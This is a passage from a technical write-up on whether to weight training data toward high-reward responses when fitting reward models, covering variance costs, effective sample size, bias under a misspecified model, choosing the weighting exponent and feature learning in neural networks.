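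$$H^2=\big(\mathbb{E}[\,w\sqrt I\cdot\sqrt I\,]\big)^2\le \mathbb{E}[w^2I]\;\mathbb{E}[I]=K\,\mathbb{E}[I],$$

and dividing by $H^2\,\mathbb{E}[I]$ gives $K/H^2\ge 1/\mathbb{E}[I]$. The two sides are equal only if all informative pairs have the same weight.

For several parameters, the proof uses the fact that $\mathbb{E}\big[(wu+v)^\top I\,(wu+v)\big]\ge0$ for any vectors $u$ and $v$. Setting $u=-K^{-1}Hv$ gives $v^\top(\mathbb{E}[I]-HK^{-1}H)\,v\ge0$. Inverting $\mathbb{E}[I]$ and $HK^{-1}H$ reverses their order, so $H^{-1}KH^{-1}-\mathbb{E}[I]^{-1}$ has no negative eigenvalues.

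To first order, any difference between two fitted scores is a linear combination of the parameters, so the matrix version implies that weighting cannot lower the variance of any such difference, even one between two excellent responses. A developer who puts more weight on excellent responses gets noisier scores for those responses too, because in a correct model, comparisons between mediocre responses carry information about the same parameters.

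Weighting reduces precision only when pairs with different weights have to share parameters, and the loss can be small. If half of the pairs get triple weight and all pairs are equally informative about one parameter, the variance rises by a factor of $\tfrac12(1+9)/2^2=1.25$. In the length example, which had two kinds of pairs (100 against 300 words and 500 against 700), the variance doesn't rise at all if the model has a linear and a squared term. Its two parameters can then match the observed win rate for each kind exactly, whatever the weights, even in a small dataset.

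The rule that equal weights are best has one exception. Its proof requires the variance of $g$ to equal $I$, which is true if the loss is the correct negative log-likelihood. Squared error on ratings with unequal noise breaks this condition, and the best weights are then inversely proportional to the noise variance. A weight that grows with reward could reduce the variance if ratings of good responses were much more precise, but this would be a correction for noise and would be the same for every selection rule.

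### Effective sample size

If the weights are unrelated to the information in each pair, the sandwich variance is the unweighted variance multiplied by $\mathbb{E}[w^2]/\mathbb{E}[w]^2$. The weighted data are then worth

$$n_{\text{eff}}=n\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[w]^2}{\mathbb{E}[w^2]}\;\approx\;\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

equally weighted pairs. *Reconstructing and resampling* (2025), a guide to reusing gravitational-wave analyses, credits this effective sample size to Kish (1965), who introduced it as a measure of the precision lost to unequal weights.

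For best-of-N, the natural weight on a response is $NF^{N-1}$, where $F$ is its quantile in the reference distribution. Quantiles are uniform between 0 and 1, so the weight has a mean of 1 and a mean square of $N^2/(2N-1)$. The effective sample size, as a fraction of the actual sample size, is the squared mean divided by the mean square. This is $(2N-1)/N^2$, or 44% for best-of-4 and 12% for best-of-16. For the tilted policy with standard normal rewards, $\mathbb{E}[e^{2r/\beta}]=e^{2/\beta^2}$ and $\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta}]^2=e^{1/\beta^2}$, so the fraction is $e^{-1/\beta^2}$.

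For a preference pair, the fraction depends on how the developer combines the two responses' weights. The table assumes that the two responses are drawn independently from the reference distribution.

| Weight on the pair | Best-of-4 | Best-of-16 | Tilted, $\beta=1$ | Tilted, $\beta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One response's weight | 44% | 12% | 37% | 1.8% |
| Sum of both weights | 61% | 22% | 54% | 3.6% |
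| Product of both weights | 19% | 1.5% | 14% | 0.03% |

Weighting by the product makes both responses follow the target distribution, and its fraction is the square of the one in the first row. Weighting by the sum gives a larger fraction than the product because only one response in each pair follows the target, while the other still follows the reference. At a low temperature, all three fractions are too small to be useful.

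Effective sample size is only a rough guide. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) examines its derivation for importance sampling, which estimates an average under a target distribution from weighted draws. The derivation relies on several approximations, and the paper concludes that the formula is hard to defend even as a reasonable approximation. The formula depends only on the weights, so it gives the same answer whatever the developer wants to estimate. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) accepts that this can introduce a substantial error but still finds a generic measure useful.

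The sample version also always lies between 1 and $n$, which Elvira and colleagues regard as a major defect because it does not show when the variance is infinite. Exponential weights can easily have infinite variance. If rewards follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the tilted policy exists for any $\beta$ above 1, but the weights have infinite variance unless $\beta$ is above 2. At $\beta=1.5$, the variance is infinite, but the computed effective sample size would still look ordinary.

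### A running example

An example with one feature makes the cost explicit. Each response has a feature $x$, which is standard normal in the reference distribution, and its true reward is $x$. Raters report the reward plus noise with variance $s^2$. The developer fits a line, with an intercept and a slope, by weighted least squares with weights $e^{cx}$. The model is correct, since the truth is a line. (A curved truth would make it wrong, which changes the conclusion.)

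The weights shift the distribution of $x$ from mean 0 to mean $c$ and leave its variance at 1. The weighted distribution is the tilted policy at $\beta=1/c$, so a larger $c$ means a lower temperature.

The error in the fitted slope is

$$\hat b-1\approx\frac{\sum_i w_i(x_i-c)\,\varepsilon_i}{\sum_i w_i(x_i-c)^2},$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is the noise in rating $i$. In the denominator, $\mathbb{E}[e^{cx}(x-c)^2]=e^{c^2/2}$. The variance of the numerator involves the squared weights, and $\mathbb{E}[e^{2cx}(x-c)^2]=e^{2c^2}(1+c^2)$. Together these give

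$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat b)\approx\frac{s^2}{n}\,(1+c^2)\,e^{c^2},$$

compared with $s^2/n$ for equal weights.

| $c$ | $\beta$ | Increase predicted by effective sample size | Actual increase in slope variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 times | 5.4 times |
| 2 | 0.5 | 55 times | 273 times |

The extra factor of $1+c^2$ arises because the heaviest weights fall on the ratings that most influence the slope. The weighted data are centred on $x=c$, but the squared weights $e^{2cx}$ concentrate around $x=2c$, so the ratings that contribute most of the noise lie about $c$ beyond the centre. Noise in a rating affects the slope in proportion to the rating's distance from the centre. Effective sample size doesn't include this effect because it depends only on the weights.

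Elvira and colleagues found the same discrepancy when they estimated the mean of a standard normal distribution from draws whose mean was off by up to 3. The formula overstated the true effective sample size at 4, 16 and 256 draws, and the error grew with the shift. They trace the error to a step in the derivation that drops a term relating an observation's weight to its squared distance from the mean. For a large number of draws, that term produces exactly the factor $1+c^2$.

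When the data are comparisons instead of ratings, effective sample size can give the exact increase in variance. Suppose the model is $r_\theta=\theta x$ and the developer weights each pair by $e^{c(x_a+x_b)/2}$. Because $x_a$ and $x_b$ are independent normal variables with equal variance, their sum is independent of their difference. The weight depends only on the sum and the information only on the difference, so weighting multiplies the variance by exactly $e^{c^2/2}$, or 1.6 at $c=1$. These weights move the mean of each response only to $c/2$. Moving both means to $c$ requires the product weight $e^{c(x_a+x_b)}$, which multiplies the variance by $e^{2c^2}$, or 7.4 at $c=1$.

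The slope's variance translates directly into a loss of value. A policy tilted with slope $\hat b$ has an average reward of $\hat bc$ and a KL penalty of $\beta(\hat bc)^2/2$. With $\beta=1/c$, the objective comes to

$$J=\frac c2\left(1-(\hat b-1)^2\right).$$

The best possible gain over the reference is $c/2$, and the policy loses, on average, a share of it equal to the variance of the fitted slope. With $s=1$, $c=1$ and 1,000 ratings, the developer loses 0.1% of the gain with equal weights and about 0.5% with exponential ones. A fivefold increase in variance matters little when there is plenty of data for the number of parameters. With either weighting, best-of-N and a cut-off within a prompt lose nothing unless the fitted slope is negative, which reverses the order.

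The figure of 273 for $c=2$ depends on responses with $x$ near 4. Only about 1 response in 30,000 exceeds that value, so a dataset of 1,000 ratings will rarely contain one. Cutting the distribution off at 3.2, roughly the largest value expected in 1,000 draws, lowers the figure to about 30. With so few ratings, the weighted fit is less noisy than the large-sample formula predicts, but it also fails to reproduce the intended target, because the data lack the responses that should carry much of the weight.

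### Whether any other method could do better

The sandwich comparison covers only weighted versions of one loss in large samples. Shimodaira (2000) proved that equal weights are optimal in that setting. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) extended the result to finite samples and all possible methods in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*.

Let $\mathcal I_S$ be the average information matrix of one example under the reference distribution and $\mathcal I_T$ the same under the target. Ge and colleagues measure the excess loss on the target, meaning the extra negative log-likelihood compared with the true parameters. Once $n$ passes a threshold, ordinary maximum likelihood achieves, with probability at least $1-2\delta$,

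$$\text{excess loss}\;\le\; C\,\frac{\operatorname{Tr}(\mathcal I_T\mathcal I_S^{-1})\,\log(d/\delta)}{n},$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters and $C$ a constant. The inverse of $\mathcal I_S$ gives the uncertainty of the parameters, and $\mathcal I_T$ gives the effect of that uncertainty on the target loss. If reference and target are the same, the trace is just $d$.

They also prove that, for any method, any given neighbourhood contains true parameters for which the expected excess loss is at least $\operatorname{Tr}(\mathcal I_T\mathcal I_S^{-1})/(50n)$. So no method, even one that knows the target distribution, can beat the plain fit in the worst case by more than a constant and a logarithmic factor.

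In the running example, the trace is $2+c^2$, and the corresponding quantity for the weighted fit is $(2+c^2)e^{c^2}$. At $c=1$, weighting therefore multiplies the expected squared error of the scores on target responses by 2.7. This is smaller than the factor of 5.4 for the slope because the total also includes the error in the overall level of the scores, which weighting increases less. The level cancels out of the policy, so the factor that matters to the developer is 5.4.

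The upper bound assumes that a known parametric family contains the true model, that gradients and second derivatives of the loss concentrate around their averages, and that the loss has a bounded third derivative and a single minimum. The lower bound also requires invertible information matrices that change smoothly with the parameters. The paper's guarantee for weighted fits requires a bounded ratio of target to reference probability, which neither of these bounds needs. Exponential weights on normally distributed rewards have no upper limit, so that guarantee does not cover them.

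The theorem applies only above a threshold sample size. In linear regression, the threshold is about $d$ examples when the shift is small, but grows to $d^3$ when it is large. For logistic regression, which includes the Bradley-Terry model with linear features, it is $d^4(1+r^6)$, where $r$ is the size of the shift. With 100 features, that is 100 million examples even with no shift. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this threshold may not be tight, since it comes from a general argument. The lower bound and the trace also differ by a factor of 50, so the theorem alone doesn't rule out another method beating the plain fit by a factor of 2 or 5.

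Ge and colleagues argue that their setting is increasingly realistic because modern models are large enough to be approximately correct. But a reward model with billions of parameters and a few hundred thousand comparisons falls far short of the threshold, and its information matrix has no inverse because many settings of its parameters produce the same scores. Ge and colleagues also point out that Ma and colleagues (2023) proved the opposite result for a class of kernel models, which have infinitely many parameters. The unweighted fit of those models can be suboptimal under covariate shift.

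### Fitting for the decision

Weighting is a mild way to adapt the fit to its later use. A more radical way is to drop the likelihood and choose the parameters whose decisions would have performed best on the data. For a reward model, this would mean choosing $\theta$ to maximize the estimated value of the policy built from $r_\theta$.

Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, compared this integrated approach with fitting by maximum likelihood first and optimising afterwards. They measured regret, the gap between the true expected cost of the chosen decision and that of the best one. With a correct model, both regrets shrink in proportion to $1/n$, so they compared the limiting distributions of $n$ times the regret. Fitting first gives a stochastically smaller limit, meaning that the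 probability of the scaled regret exceeding any given threshold is no higher than with the integrated approach. Its average scaled regret and its chance of a very bad outcome are therefore also no higher in the limit.

The proof resembles the argument for weights. Near the optimum, regret is the same quadratic function of the parameter error for both approaches, and only the covariance of the parameter estimates differs. The Cramér-Rao bound, a limit on the precision of estimates, implies that maximum likelihood has the smallest covariance in large samples. A lemma shows that for Gaussian errors, a smaller covariance makes any such quadratic function stochastically smaller.

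The result requires a correct model, a unique best parameter value, and costs and optimal decisions that vary smoothly with the parameters. It also holds when the decision depends on context, as a response depends on its prompt. A tilted policy can fit these conditions because it varies smoothly with the reward. The theorem doesn't cover choosing one of $N$ listed responses, because that choice jumps from one option to another. But Elmachtoub and colleagues cite work by Hu and colleagues (2022) on linear objectives, which include picking the option with the highest expected reward. With a correct model, fitting the model before optimizing can do better for these objectives too, and its regret can even shrink at a faster rate.

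Elmachtoub and colleagues tested small samples on a stocking problem in which a retailer orders several products before seeing the demand, and pays 1 for each unsold unit and 5 for each missing one. With 10 to 50 observations and a correct model of demand, fitting first had the lowest regret at every sample size. The theory seems to hold even for small samples, but this model had only one unknown parameter, so 10 observations were plenty. They warn that in high dimensions, a correct model may need so many parameters that its variance becomes a problem, and a smaller, wrong model may do better.

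The theorem also does not cover models that are almost correct. A follow-up paper, *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025), criticises the earlier result because its ranking flips as soon as the model is wrong by any amount. The follow-up shows that with finite samples the change is gradual, and fitting first can keep its advantage when the model is slightly wrong. *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (Lan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same conclusion for large samples by letting the model's error shrink as the data grow. If that error shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$, the ranking for a correct model still holds.

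## Theory for a wrong model: when weighting pays

If the reward model is misspecified, training with equal weights leaves an error on the target distribution that more data can't remove. Weighting can reduce that error, but it increases variance.

### The best approximation depends on the weights

*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) gives the standard analysis for parametric models under covariate shift. As the training set grows, a weighted fit converges to the parameters that minimise the weighted average loss over the reference distribution. With equal weights, these parameters minimise the KL divergence between the true and predicted label distributions, averaged over reference responses.

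The developer wants the parameters that minimise the same divergence averaged over target responses. The importance weight, $\pi_T/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, achieves this because the reference probability cancels:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\!\left[\frac{\pi_T(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\,\ell_\theta(y)\right]=\sum_y \pi_T(y)\,\ell_\theta(y)=\mathbb{E}_{T}[\ell_\theta(y)].$$

Nothing in this argument requires a correct model. It does require that every response with positive target probability also has positive reference probability.

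Flexible models can be wrong too. A model limited to smooth functions, for instance, cannot exactly represent a reward that drops abruptly when a program fails to compile. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* extends Shimodaira's result to kernel ridge regression, which picks a function from a space that may have infinitely many dimensions. The fit converges to the function in that space closest to the truth, and the weights determine which function is closest. With a more flexible model, the closest functions under different weights are more alike, so weighting makes less difference to the fit.

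### Flattening

Full importance weights remove the bias on the target but can make the fit unstable. Shimodaira's compromise was to raise them to a power $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$w_\lambda(y)=\left(\frac{\pi_T(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\lambda}.$$

Equal weights correspond to $\lambda=0$ and full importance weights to $\lambda=1$. For the tilted policy, the flattened weight is proportional to $e^{\lambda r/\beta}$, which is the full weight for a policy at the higher temperature $\beta/\lambda$. Flattening is therefore equivalent to training for a policy between the reference and the actual target.

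There are other ways to trade bias for stability. In *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007) also mention keeping the full weights and adding a penalty on the parameters. Another option is to clip the weights at a maximum. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* shows that clipping can speed up convergence if the maximum is well chosen.

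### The running example with a curved reward

Suppose the true reward in the running example is $x+\delta x^2$ instead of $x$, but the developer still fits a line to ratings with noise variance $s^2$. A line can't reproduce this curve, and $\delta$ measures how wrong the line is. At $\delta=0.05$, a response with $x=2$ is worth 2.2 instead of 2.

The target is a normal distribution with mean $c$ and variance 1, which is the policy that a line with slope 1 produces at temperature $\beta=1/c$. Flattened weights $e^{\lambda cx}$ shift the training distribution to mean $m=\lambda c$. Writing $x=m+z$, where $z$ is standard normal under the weighted distribution, gives

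$$x+\delta x^2=\text{constant}+(1+2\delta m)\,z+\delta z^2 .$$

Since $z^2$ is uncorrelated with $z$, the best line has slope $1+2\delta m$, the slope of the true curve at the centre of the weighted data. The best slope on the target is $1+2\delta c$. A fit with exponent $\lambda$ therefore misses it by $2\delta c(1-\lambda)$, however many ratings there are. The variance is the one for a correct model with $\lambda c$ in place of $c$, so the mean squared error of the slope is about

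$$4c^2(1-\lambda)^2\delta^2+\frac{s^2}{n}\,(1+\lambda^2c^2)\,e^{\lambda^2c^2}.$$

Even the best line misses the curved part, $\delta(z^2-1)$, which adds its variance, $2\delta^2$, to the scores' squared error on the target. This term is 0.005 at $\delta=0.05$ and is the same for every $\lambda$.

The curved part also acts as noise in the fit, a smaller effect that the variance formula leaves out. This noise adds $\delta^2(m^6+13m^4+34m^2+10)$ to $s^2(1+m^2)$. With $\delta=0.05$ and $s=1$, it raises the variance by 2.5% at $m=0$, 7% at $m=1$ and 21% at $m=2$.

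The table gives the mean squared error of the slope for $c=2$, $s=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, without that extra noise.

| $\lambda$ | Squared bias | Error, $n=1{,}000$ | Error, $n=100{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal weights) | 0.040 | 0.041 | 0.040 |
| 0.25 | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.010 |
| 0.75 | 0.003 | 0.033 | 0.003 |
| 1 (full weights) | 0 | 0.273 | 0.003 |

A hundred times more data barely reduces the equal-weight fit's error, because nearly all of it is bias. The fully weighted fit's error is all variance, so it falls by a factor of 100. The best exponent rises from about 0.5 with 1,000 ratings to about 0.9 with 100,000.

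The figure of 0.273 overstates the variance, for the same reason that the 273-fold increase overstates it for a correct model. With the distribution cut off at 3.2, the variance is about 0.03, so full weighting would do about as well as equal weights. Half-strength weights would still be about twice as good as either.

These differences have only a small effect on the policy's performance. Ignoring sampling noise, a policy built from a line with slope $b$ improves on the reference by $2b-0.8b^2$ in the objective $J$. The best slope is 1.25, which improves $J$ by 1.25. The equal-weight slope of 1 achieves 96% of that gain, the half-strength slope of 1.1 achieves 98.6%, and the fully weighted slope of 1.2 achieves 99.8%. Full weighting stops at 1.2 because the developer based the weights on an earlier line with slope 1. Weights based on the true reward would give 1.25. Best-of-N within a prompt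 gains nothing from weighting here, because all of these slopes are positive.

Similar results hold for preference pairs. The difference in true reward between two responses is $(x_a-x_b)\big(1+\delta(x_a+x_b)\big)$. For small reward differences, where the logistic function is nearly straight, the fitted slope converges to 1 plus $\delta$ times the weighted average of $x_a+x_b$. The weight $e^{c(x_a+x_b)/2}$ gives a slope of $1+\delta c$ and removes only half of the bias, while the product weight $e^{c(x_a+x_b)}$ removes all of it. The symmetric weight $e^{(r_a+r_b)/2\beta}$ is therefore the product weight flattened with $\lambda=0.5$.

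### How wrong the model must be

Full weighting beats equal weighting when the squared bias it removes exceeds the variance it adds. Setting the two errors equal gives the break-even size of $\delta$:

$$\delta^\star=\frac{s}{2c\sqrt n}\sqrt{(1+c^2)e^{c^2}-1}.$$

This is $1.05\,s/\sqrt n$ at $c=1$ and $4.1\,s/\sqrt n$ at $c=2$. With $s=1$ and 1,000 ratings, the values are 0.033 and 0.13. The second value is again too high for a dataset of that size because it uses the same inflated variance.

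The next table varies $\delta$ at $c=1$, with $s=1$ and 1,000 ratings. It includes the extra noise from the curve.

| $\delta$ | Equal weights | $\lambda=0.5$ | Full weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0010 | 0.0016 | 0.0054 |
| 0.02 | 0.0026 | 0.0020 | 0.0055 |
| 0.05 | 0.0110 | 0.0042 | 0.0058 |
| 0.1 | 0.0411 | 0.0119 | 0.0070 |
| 0.2 | 0.1614 | 0.0426 | 0.0117 |

Equal weights are best only in the first row. Half-strength weights overtake them at $\delta=0.45\,s/\sqrt n$, or 0.014 here, well before full weighting does.

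In this example, a small enough amount of weighting helps whenever $\delta$ isn't zero. For small $\lambda$ the squared bias falls in proportion to $\lambda$, while the variance rises only in proportion to $\lambda^2$. If the target is also close to the reference, minimising the sum gives

$$\lambda^\star\approx\frac{2n\delta^2}{2n\delta^2+s^2}.$$

The best exponent is then one half when $\delta=0.71\,s/\sqrt n$, and it approaches 1 as the amount of data grows. The best exponent is lower for more distant targets, because the variance rises exponentially. With $c=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and 1,000 ratings, the approximation gives an exponent of 0.83 and the full formula gives about 0.7.

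A reward model with a fixed flaw therefore behaves like a correct model on a small dataset and like a badly wrong one on a large dataset. The break-even point shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, the same rate at which Lan and colleagues found the ranking of decision methods changes.

### When the equal-weight slope has the wrong sign

The best slope on the target is negative if $\delta<-1/(2c)$, but the equal-weight slope is 1 for every $\delta$. For example, if $c=2$ and $\delta=-0.5$, the true reward is $x-x^2/2$, which peaks at $x=1$ and then falls. The best slope on the target is then $-1$.

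Suppose earlier training has moved the language model to the target, so its responses have $x$ around 2, and a developer now uses best-of-16 on them. The equal-weight model picks the response with the largest $x$, about 3.8 on average, and the average true reward is $-3.5$. Picking at random would give an average of $-0.5$. The fully weighted model picks the response with the smallest $x$, and the average true reward is about 0.1, where the maximum possible is 0.5.

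Flattening can undo this benefit. At $\lambda=0.5$ the slope is exactly zero, so the scores carry no information, and at smaller $\lambda$ its sign is still wrong. At full weight, the curve also raises the variance of the fit to about 22 times what rating noise alone would cause. Even with 100,000 ratings, the fully weighted slope has a standard deviation of 0.24.

The weighted model is accurate only near the distribution the weights describe. If the developer instead uses its slope of $-1$ to tilt the original reference at $\beta=0.5$, the policy moves to $x$ around $-2$, where the reward is very low. $J$ drops to $-5.5$, compared with $-1.5$ for the equal-weight model and $-0.5$ for the original reference. Recomputing the weights from each new model and refitting makes things worse, as the slope goes from $1$ to $-1$, then $3$, then $-5$.

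This happens because the first reward model was too wrong to locate the target. Weights $e^{r/\beta}$ based on the true reward centre the data on $x=0.67$ and give the best possible slope, $1/3$, with $J=-0.17$. In the milder example with $\delta=0.05$, repeated refitting does converge to the best slope (1, 1.2, 1.24, 1.248, ...). A developer who takes weights from an earlier reward model therefore needs that model to be roughly right about where the good responses are.

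### Fitting for the decision when the model is wrong

The integrated approach, which chooses parameters by the estimated value of the resulting decisions, does worse than maximum likelihood when the model is correct. To compare the two when the model is wrong, *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub et al.) expands the regret of each approach into a constant, a term of order $1/\sqrt n$ and a term of order $1/n$.

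The constant is the regret that remains with unlimited data. It is never larger for the integrated approach than for maximum likelihood, because the integrated approach converges by construction to the parameters that give the best decisions. Small changes in the parameters have no first-order effect at that optimum, so the $1/\sqrt n$ term is zero for the integrated approach. Maximum likelihood generally converges to a different point, where the slope of the value is not zero, so random errors in the parameters have a first-order effect on the regret. Elmachtoub and colleagues call the two advantages together a "double benefit".

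The curved example with $\delta=0.05$ and $c=2$ has both. With unlimited data, the regret relative to the true tilted policy is 0.056 for the equal-weight line and 0.006 for the best line. At the equal-weight slope, $J$ rises by 0.4 per unit of slope. With 1,000 ratings the slope has a standard deviation of 0.032, so the regret varies by about 0.013 around its unlimited-data value. At the best slope the derivative of $J$ is zero, so the regret has no first-order variation.

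Neither approach always has the smaller $1/n$ term, but maximum likelihood does when the model is correct or nearly correct. Combining all three terms gives the following regimes for the probability that the regret exceeds a threshold.

| Model | Threshold between the two limits | Threshold above both limits |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly wrong | Maximum likelihood almost always exceeds it, the integrated approach almost never | The integrated approach is no worse, up to a small error |
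| Slightly wrong | Same as above | Maximum likelihood is no worse at high thresholds, up to a small error |
| Correct | Does not arise, since the limits coincide | Maximum likelihood is better, up to a small error |

In the middle row, maximum likelihood protects against very large regrets, even though the integrated approach does better in the limit. A developer who mainly fears a very bad outcome might therefore prefer equal weights when the model is slightly wrong. Elmachtoub and colleagues call this advantage relatively minor and say it holds only under restrictive conditions.

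They measure how wrong a model is by the gap between the two limits of the regret, and by how much the curvature and variance matrices change when the true distribution replaces the fitted one. The gap can be zero even when the matrices change, because a model can be wrong in ways that don't affect the decision. In that case, extra decision-focused fitting brings no lasting gain.

Their results apply only partly to weighting. A weighted fit still minimises prediction error, with more emphasis on the target. But the tilted policy's loss is approximately the variance of the errors on the target divided by $2\beta$. Fitting with full weights for the right target minimises nearly that quantity, so it has both benefits, up to the approximation. The theory again does not cover best-of-N.

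The finite-sample guarantees are also weak for large models. One error term scales as $q^{9/4}/\sqrt n$, where $q$ is the number of parameters and $n$ is the number of examples. Ignoring the unknown constant, with 100 parameters this term falls below 1 only after about a billion examples. The regimes are a guide to what happens when data are plentiful relative to parameters, which is seldom true of a neural reward model.

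### Deciding without knowing how wrong the model is

A developer doesn't know $\delta$ in advance. If the form of the error were known, the developer could add a squared term to the line and test whether its coefficient differs from zero. With equal weights, the standard error of that coefficient is $s/\sqrt{2n}$, or $0.71\,s/\sqrt n$. The break-even point is therefore 1.5 standard errors at $c=1$ and 5.8 at $c=2$. A test at the 5% level would detect curvature of break-even size about a third of the time at $c=1$ and almost always at $c=2$.

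But a developer who knows that a squared term is missing should usually add it. With $c=2$, $s=1$ and 1,000 ratings, an equal-weight fit with the squared term has a total error variance of 0.010 on the target. The line at $\lambda=0.5$ has 0.020, including the 0.005 that no line can remove. The wrong model is preferable only when there are few data. With 100 ratings, the fit with the squared term has 0.10 and the equal-weight line has 0.055.

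A more general test, which requires no guess about the form of the model's error, compares the weighted and unweighted fits. If the model is correct, both converge to the same parameters, so a gap larger than chance would explain is evidence that the model is wrong. Econometricians call this kind of comparison a Hausman test. In the running example, the average gap in slope is $2c\delta$, and the variance of the gap is the variance of the weighted slope minus that of the unweighted slope. At the break-even point, the average gap equals exactly one standard deviation of the gap.

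A 5% test detects a gap of that size only 17% of the time, so a non-significant result is poor evidence that equal weights are better. A more sensible rule is to subtract the expected noise from the squared observed gap and use full weights if the remainder exceeds the added variance. It does when the observed gap is more than 1.4 standard deviations. Choosing wrongly near the break-even point does little harm, because both fits are about equally good there.

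Choosing $\lambda$ directly avoids the yes-or-no decision. Shimodaira adapted Akaike's information criterion (AIC), which estimates the loss on new data by adding a penalty for fitted parameters to the training loss. His version estimates the loss on the target. It gives the training losses full importance weights, whatever $\lambda$ the fit used, and changes the penalty to match. For a line with squared error in the running example, treating the model as correct when computing the penalty, this comes to

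$$\frac{2s^2}{n}\,(2+c^2)\,e^{\lambda c^2}.$$

At $c=0$ the correction reduces to the usual AIC penalty for two parameters, $4s^2/n$. At $c=2$, with $s=1$ and 1,000 ratings, it is 0.012 for equal weights, 0.089 for $\lambda=0.5$ and 0.66 for full weights. Without it, heavily weighted fits would look much better than they are, because they fit the noise in the examples that dominate the weighted loss.

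Sugiyama and colleagues proposed a cross-validation method that needs no such formula. Cross-validation fits the model on part of the data and measures its loss on the rest. Their version multiplies the loss on each held-out example by that example's full importance weight, so that the weighted losses average to the target loss. They prove that leaving out one example at a time gives an unbiased estimate of the target loss for a fit to $n-1$ examples. The proof holds for any loss and fitting method if the importance weights are known.

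They tested importance-weighted cross-validation by fitting a line to a wave-shaped curve. The training inputs were centred on 1 and the test inputs on 2, with 150 noisy training examples per run. Over 1,000 runs, choosing the best $\lambda$ with hindsight gave an average test error of 0.069, of which noise in the outputs accounts for 0.0625. Importance-weighted cross-validation gave 0.077. Ordinary cross-validation gave 0.356, because it measures loss on the training distribution and so favours weights that suit the training inputs rather than the test inputs. In a classification task with artificial data, the error rates were 9.0% with hindsight, 10.8% with importance-weighted cross-validation and 13.2% with ordinary cross-validation.

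The gains were smaller in their application to brain-computer interfaces, which classify a person's intended movements from electrical activity on the scalp. They had 14 recordings from 5 people, and the signals had drifted between training and test sessions. The best $\lambda$ in hindsight beat equal weights in 8 recordings and matched them in the other 6. The $\lambda$ chosen by weighted cross-validation beat equal weights in 5 recordings and did worse in 1. Three of those five improvements came from the same person, and the test sets contained at most 126 examples, so one percentage point is about one example. Drift alone didn't determine the benefit, since the two recordings with the largest drift gained nothing from cross-validated weights. This is consistent with the theory, because drift does no lasting harm to a correct model.

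Weighted validation has two further weaknesses for reward models. The importance weights come from an estimated reward, so an error in the earlier reward model can distort both the fit and its validation. The validation losses also need full weights, even when the fit uses flattened ones. At $c=2$, half of the target lies above $x=2$, but only 2.3% of the reference does, so about 23 ratings in 1,000 represent that half of the target.

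Fresh labels on responses from the target avoid the second problem, and also the first if the developer samples the responses from the actual policy. Suppose the developer wants to know whether equal or half-strength weights are better in the example with $c=2$ and $\delta=0.05$. The two fitted slopes differ from the best slope by 0.2 and 0.1. After the developer subtracts each fit's average error on the target, the mean squared errors differ by 0.03, and the difference on a single rating has a standard deviation of about 0.2. About 200 target ratings are enough to separate the fits by two standard errors. The same comparison takes more than 50,000 importance-weighted ratings from the reference.

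## What weighting does when the reward model is a neural network

In the running example, the developer chose the feature in advance and only fitted a line to it. A neural network also has to learn which features matter, and weighting the data affects that too. A large network may fit every training example, leaving no training error for the weighting to shift from one response to another.

### Learning the features

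Higuchi and colleagues analyse a network that first learns its features and then its scores. Each response is a list of $d$ numbers, which are independent and standard normal under the reference distribution. The reward depends on only one direction in this space:

$$r^*(x)=g(\theta\cdot x),$$

where $\theta$ is an unknown vector of length 1 and $g$ is a polynomial with an upper limit, such as $u-u^2/2$. Statisticians call this a single-index model. Raters report the reward plus noise spread evenly between $-\tau$ and $\tau$, so the data are scalar ratings and not preference pairs.

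The network has one hidden layer of $m$ neurons. Neuron $j$ applies a fixed activation function to $w_j\cdot x$ plus an offset, and the score is the average of the neurons' outputs, each multiplied by a coefficient $a_j$. In the first stage, the coefficients stay at small random values and training adjusts only the directions $w_j$. An example with rating $y$ gets weight $e^{y/\beta_1}$ in this stage.

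Each training step uses one new rating and moves $w_j$ by an amount proportional, to leading order, to $y\,e^{y/\beta_1}$. Weighting therefore has the same effect on the first stage as replacing every rating $y$ with $y\,e^{y/\beta_1}$. This can help if the original ratings carry little information about $\theta$. A randomly chosen starting direction overlaps with $\theta$ by only about $1/\sqrt d$. If $k$ is the lowest degree of Hermite polynomial in $\theta\cdot x$ that correlates with the rating, training needs on the order of $d^{k-1}$ ratings to increase this overlap substantially, or $d$ if $k=1$. (Hermite polynomials of different degrees are uncorrelated under a normal distribution.)

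Take $g(u)=-(u^4-6u^2+3)$, which is minus the fourth Hermite polynomial. It has no correlation with $u$, $u^2$ or $u^3$, so with equal weights $k=4$, and 100 dimensions call for something like a million ratings. The weighted rating expands to

$$y\,e^{y/\beta_1}=y+\frac{y^2}{\beta_1}+\frac{y^3}{2\beta_1^2}+\dots$$

and $y^2$ does correlate with $u^2$. The degree drops to 2 and the requirement to about $100\,\beta_1^2$, ignoring constants and logarithms.

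That large reduction depends on an unusual reward. If the reward has any overall upward or downward trend in $\theta\cdot x$, as $u-u^2/2$ does, the degree is already 1 and weighting cannot lower it. Squaring the ratings instead of using exponential weights would also bring the degree down to 2 in this example.

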